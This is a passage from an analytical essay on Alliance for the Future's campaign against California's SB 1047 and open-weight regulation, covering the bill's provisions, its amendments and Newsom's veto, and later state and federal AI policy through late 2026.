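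Mowshowitz put this bluntly in a section heading that called open weights unsafe and added "Nothing Can Fix This". But he was less worried about the models of the day. When Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would release its model Grok, he expected no especially bad misuse of it. He worried that each release makes the next more likely, until someone publishes a model with dangers nobody can fix. He complained that too many people ask only whether a model is dangerous now.

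That makes the safety case hard to test, since Mowshowitz predicted a long run of harmless releases. It also means AFTF can fairly ask at what level of ability the releases should stop. Many safety organisations have avoided answering by staying neutral on open weights.

AFTF's strongest reply is the warning it borrowed from LeCun about leaving AI to a handful of companies. Safety advocates cannot dismiss this warning, because they often worry about concentrated power too. The public also cannot count on companies to keep their models open without encouragement. By March 2024, Mistral, a French company that had made its name by publishing weights, was keeping its best models private for what Mowshowitz called ordinary business reasons.

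Closed models can leak as well. The same post describes an attack by researchers at Google and elsewhere that used the public service to extract one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. The method did not extend to whole models. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to make the attack harder. A developer cannot make that kind of repair to weights already on other people's computers.

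By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, which neither side had planned for. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as the top open-weight model in one independent ranking. An American ban on publishing weights would not remove Kimi from anybody's computer. It would leave American start-ups to choose between renting closed models at home and building on Chinese ones, which is close to what AFTF's passages on national security would lead a reader to fear. A safety advocate can still reply that the best closed models are some months ahead, which gives banks and hospitals time to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities.

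Moonshot also took a precaution that use-based law would not have required. It removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Kimi's predecessor had scored 33%. So a developer can make an open model somewhat safer before release, and Moonshot did so without any American law requiring it. But the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the precaution removed only a small part of the gain.

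### Nuclear power, Gemini and jobs

Three of the manifesto's factual claims need checking, including its claim that nuclear power is banned. Nuclear power is severely restricted, not banned. An observer whom Mowshowitz quotes put the cost of federal approval for a small reactor design at about half a billion dollars, with a 12,000-page application and two million pages of supporting material. However, several states, including California, effectively forbid new plants until there is a permanent place for the waste.

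The claim that government policy caused Gemini's bias is less well supported. The sentence that Alliance for the Future quotes from Google's paper is only about outside testers, and the remark about engineering hours does not show who asked for the work. Biden's order did have a section on equity and civil rights, so Google may have been trying to please the White House. Members of Congress reasonably wanted to know whether the administration had influenced the company, but the manifesto's two quotations do not show whether it had.

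The evidence on AI's effect on work is mixed and mostly about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

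None of these studies measures whether the remaining work is "more vitally human", as Chau promised. Many people get their first office job doing dull, routine paperwork. The studies do suggest that young people may lose that start before anyone gets the better work, a problem Chau overlooked.

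## The campaign against SB 1047 and what followed

AFTF's first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill to put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, the month before the manifesto appeared. Most of those developers have their headquarters in California, so the law would have worked almost like a national one. The bill was close to what the manifesto warned about, because it was model-level regulation and would have created a new government office.

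### What the bill required

The version that senators considered in the spring covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and any model likely to perform about as well. Probably no model then available was that large. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain "hazardous capabilities". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists these capabilities, which included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

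A developer who could rule these out had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and hold back the release if an unreasonable risk remained. A new Frontier Model Division would review the certificates and issue guidance. The state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

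### Start-ups and open models

Chau set out AFTF's case in *Block SB 1047*, an article in From the New World, soon after the state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. He predicted that it would entrench large companies, "unfairly target open source" and hand power to "unelected decels", meaning people who want to slow technology down. He also brought up human extinction, which the manifesto had avoided. He called the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, an extremist organisation for thinking extinction likely.

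Chau's most interesting argument was that a fixed computing threshold would cover more companies every year as computing got cheaper. He expected the bill to cover at least one model within a year and a wide range within about four years. The clause on similar performance would also cover a start-up that found a cheaper way to match the leaders.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, had already answered an earlier version of this complaint, mentioning Chau by name. He thought the clause was right because a model's danger depends on what it can do, whatever it cost to train. That is true of a model that helps someone build a bioweapon, but an ability that looks alarming in 2024 may be ordinary by 2028, once defenders have adapted. A fixed threshold would then burden companies for little benefit.

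By mid-June, lawmakers had given the start-ups what they wanted. They had removed the similar-performance clause, and the bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. Only the legislature could change that figure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Chau's other technical complaint was about "derivative models". The bill's spring text made developers answerable for these, and defined them to include any combination of a model with other software. Chau argued that a developer could be liable if its model wrote a harmless introductory email and a criminal added a link to malware. The example is weak because the email would have to contribute to a catastrophe of the kind listed in the bill, and one that would be much harder to cause without such a model.

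But the definition did have a flaw. Someone could take a published model, spend a fortune training it further, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. Jon Askonas, an AFTF board member, also pointed this out. Mowshowitz conceded the point to Chau and proposed that responsibility pass to the second developer once it had used a quarter of the original computing or 10²⁶ calculations, whichever was less. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an article mostly about opponents' false claims, also counts this among the bill's real problems. The June text fixed the flaw by treating anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ calculations as its developer.

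AFTF also feared that start-ups would find fewer open models to build on. Brookings partly agrees. It says a jury might find that a company was careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities, because a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it adds that ordinary negligence law may already expose the company to the same verdict. That is a fair reply, though a company's lawyers would probably worry more about a specific statute that the attorney general could enforce.

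### Jail for thoughtcrime

AFTF's call to action was much cruder than Chau's article. According to Transformer, it said the bill would create an "unaccountable" Division with "police powers" that could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Brookings quotes the line as the most hyperbolic version of a common error, without naming AFTF.

The claim was false. The Division could review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but it could not arrest or sue anybody. According to Brookings, perjury in California requires a person to state that something is true while knowing it is false. The spring text also excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days and stopped running the model. Wiener (2024) made the same point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a reply to two investment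 firms that had spread a similar story. He wrote that developers do not commit perjury by making a wrong prediction about a model, or because the model goes on to cause harm.

One official document partly supported Chau. He quoted the state senate's Appropriations Committee as expecting "hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties for increased incarceration costs" from the wider scope of felony perjury. If he quoted it correctly, the committee thought somebody might go to jail for lying on the new forms. That doesn't show that developers would go to jail for failing to foresee how people used their models, as Chau claimed. The sum is also small, enough to keep perhaps a handful of people in jail for a year.

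Chau made a better argument in passing, warning of "selective weaponization and harassment" in a thread that Mowshowitz quoted. Mowshowitz replied that prosecutors almost never charge anyone with perjury, and put the federal total at 300 to 400 cases a year out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. But a rarely charged crime is convenient for a prosecutor with a grudge, and Brookings notes that some people had warned of this kind of abuse. Someone who must sign a statement about a system nobody fully understands might reasonably not want to depend on a prosecutor's judgment.

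Wiener also answered the charge at a town hall. "I don't think this is thought policing," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He added that he had turned down advocacy groups that wanted developers to need a licence for large models. His letter likewise told the investors that nobody would need the government's permission to train or release a model. That slightly understated the bill's requirements. Under the June text, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The certificate was not a licence, but the effect on a company waiting for one might have been much the same.

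At the same event, Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said that the catastrophes described in the bill were already illegal, but that this would not stop a terrorist group. This is safety advocates' usual answer to use-based regulation.

### AFTF's part in the opposition

Chau also said that legislators had "fast tracked" the bill, which Wiener denied. The dates support Wiener, who published an outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. It went to the Judiciary Committee on 2 April. Three weeks later, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Wiener presented it to a second committee with amendments agreed at the first.

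The bill may have seemed sudden because few people had been watching. Mowshowitz wrote in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that it got little attention, despite articles in two large newspapers, until strong objections spread across social media in the spring. In his Q&A, he traced that week's outcry to the fast-track claim and complained that several prominent people who should have known better had linked to Chau's thread. This is the best evidence that AFTF had any influence on the debate, since it was early and people repeated its claims, including the wrong ones.

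Much bigger organisations soon took over the campaign. In From the New World that summer, Chau pointed to a letter from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and more than 140 start-ups, a statement from the AI Alliance and a campaign website from Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described the fight at its height without mentioning AFTF.

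The list of opponents is some evidence against the claim that the bill would entrench large companies. The AI Alliance, backed by Meta and IBM, opposed it, as did TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that this kind of regulation was premature. A rule that large companies dislike can still hurt small ones more, so their opposition does not settle the matter. But under the bill as it stood after June, a small company would have had no duties unless it spent very large sums on training.

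Chau had some mainstream support. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, had endorsed him, according to an investigation by Transformer that was mainly about Chau's remarks on race and women. It reported that Chau had repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country" and had written that a "pretty large subset" of young women were "literally undateable". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and Transformer said there was no suggestion that Thierer knew of the remarks. The derivative-model clause was badly drafted regardless of what Chau had said on these subjects.

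### The August amendments and the veto

In August Wiener amended the bill again. He replaced the penalty of perjury with civil penalties. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause one. Courts had been applying the reasonable care standard for centuries. At Anthropic's request, he also limited the attorney general to suing once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings thought this limit greatly weakened the bill. It also shows that Wiener had been careless with the facts himself, since on 1 July he had already told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred.

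In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", above all on criminal liability, but wrote that it had only gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. The manifesto's original objection, that the bill punished research rather than bad actors, still applied, and no amendment could have met it. Chau also wrote that the fines would bankrupt any individual or small company. But the bill covered only developers who had spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million retraining one, so it probably applied to few, if any, individuals.

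Chau had a stronger case about the regulator. The Center for AI Safety advertised the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division, and Chau replied that lawmakers had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. Neither description is quite right. The June text had already put a board in charge of the Division. In August, lawmakers removed the Division from the bill but kept the board, with the power to update the thresholds and issue technical guidance.

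The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the state senate approved the final text 29–9, Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opponents turned to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Chau argued against the bill in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He, Verdon, Yann LeCun and more than 200 others also signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill.

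Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and did not consider whether the system was being used in a risky setting. Those objections were consistent with AFTF's views. But he also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

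Newsom's other main reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of Chau's complaint that the bill would reach smaller developers. He worried that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law covering only large models would give the public "a false sense of security". The $100 million floor, which lawmakers added to reassure start-ups, had widened the gap in coverage that bothered him. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the alternative of regulating use was worse. He argued that if developers may build unsafe systems, the state can only tell people how they may use them, and it has no way to enforce those limits on users, let alone on the systems.

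There is no evidence that AFTF changed Newsom's mind. His veto message does not mention the group, and opponents with far more influence in California had also spoken against the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom chose Li to lead a group of researchers to propose new safeguards.

### The state laws

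A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cites the report Newsom had commissioned and calls the law a transparency act. The law has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

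The revenue test protects start-ups better than anything in SB 1047 did. A small company that trains a very large model on investors' money is exempt from the main duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. Lawmakers accepted much of what AFTF and its allies had said about small companies, but not their case against having such a law.

Other states then adopted some of the provisions California had dropped. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have required, while SB 53 allows 15 days. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according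 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, as they would have under the June version of SB 1047.

### The fight moves to Washington

AFTF had meanwhile moved on from single bills. It supported a pause on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In January 2026 it joined a coalition letter calling for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. Preemption makes sense for a group that had watched one state nearly regulate the whole industry. It is also risky, because any future administration could introduce the licensing that the group fears.

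By then the anti-regulation side had far more money than AFTF ever seems to have had. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, started with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Bores, Wiener and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech have since asked the leading laboratories to negotiate an agreement to pace their work, with outside verification.

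The policy closest to the licensing AFTF feared came from a Republican administration. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

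The manifesto had focused on stopping new agencies and licensing laws, but the Commerce Department could act without either. SB 1047 would at least have put its thresholds and duties in a public statute. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its AI testing framework.
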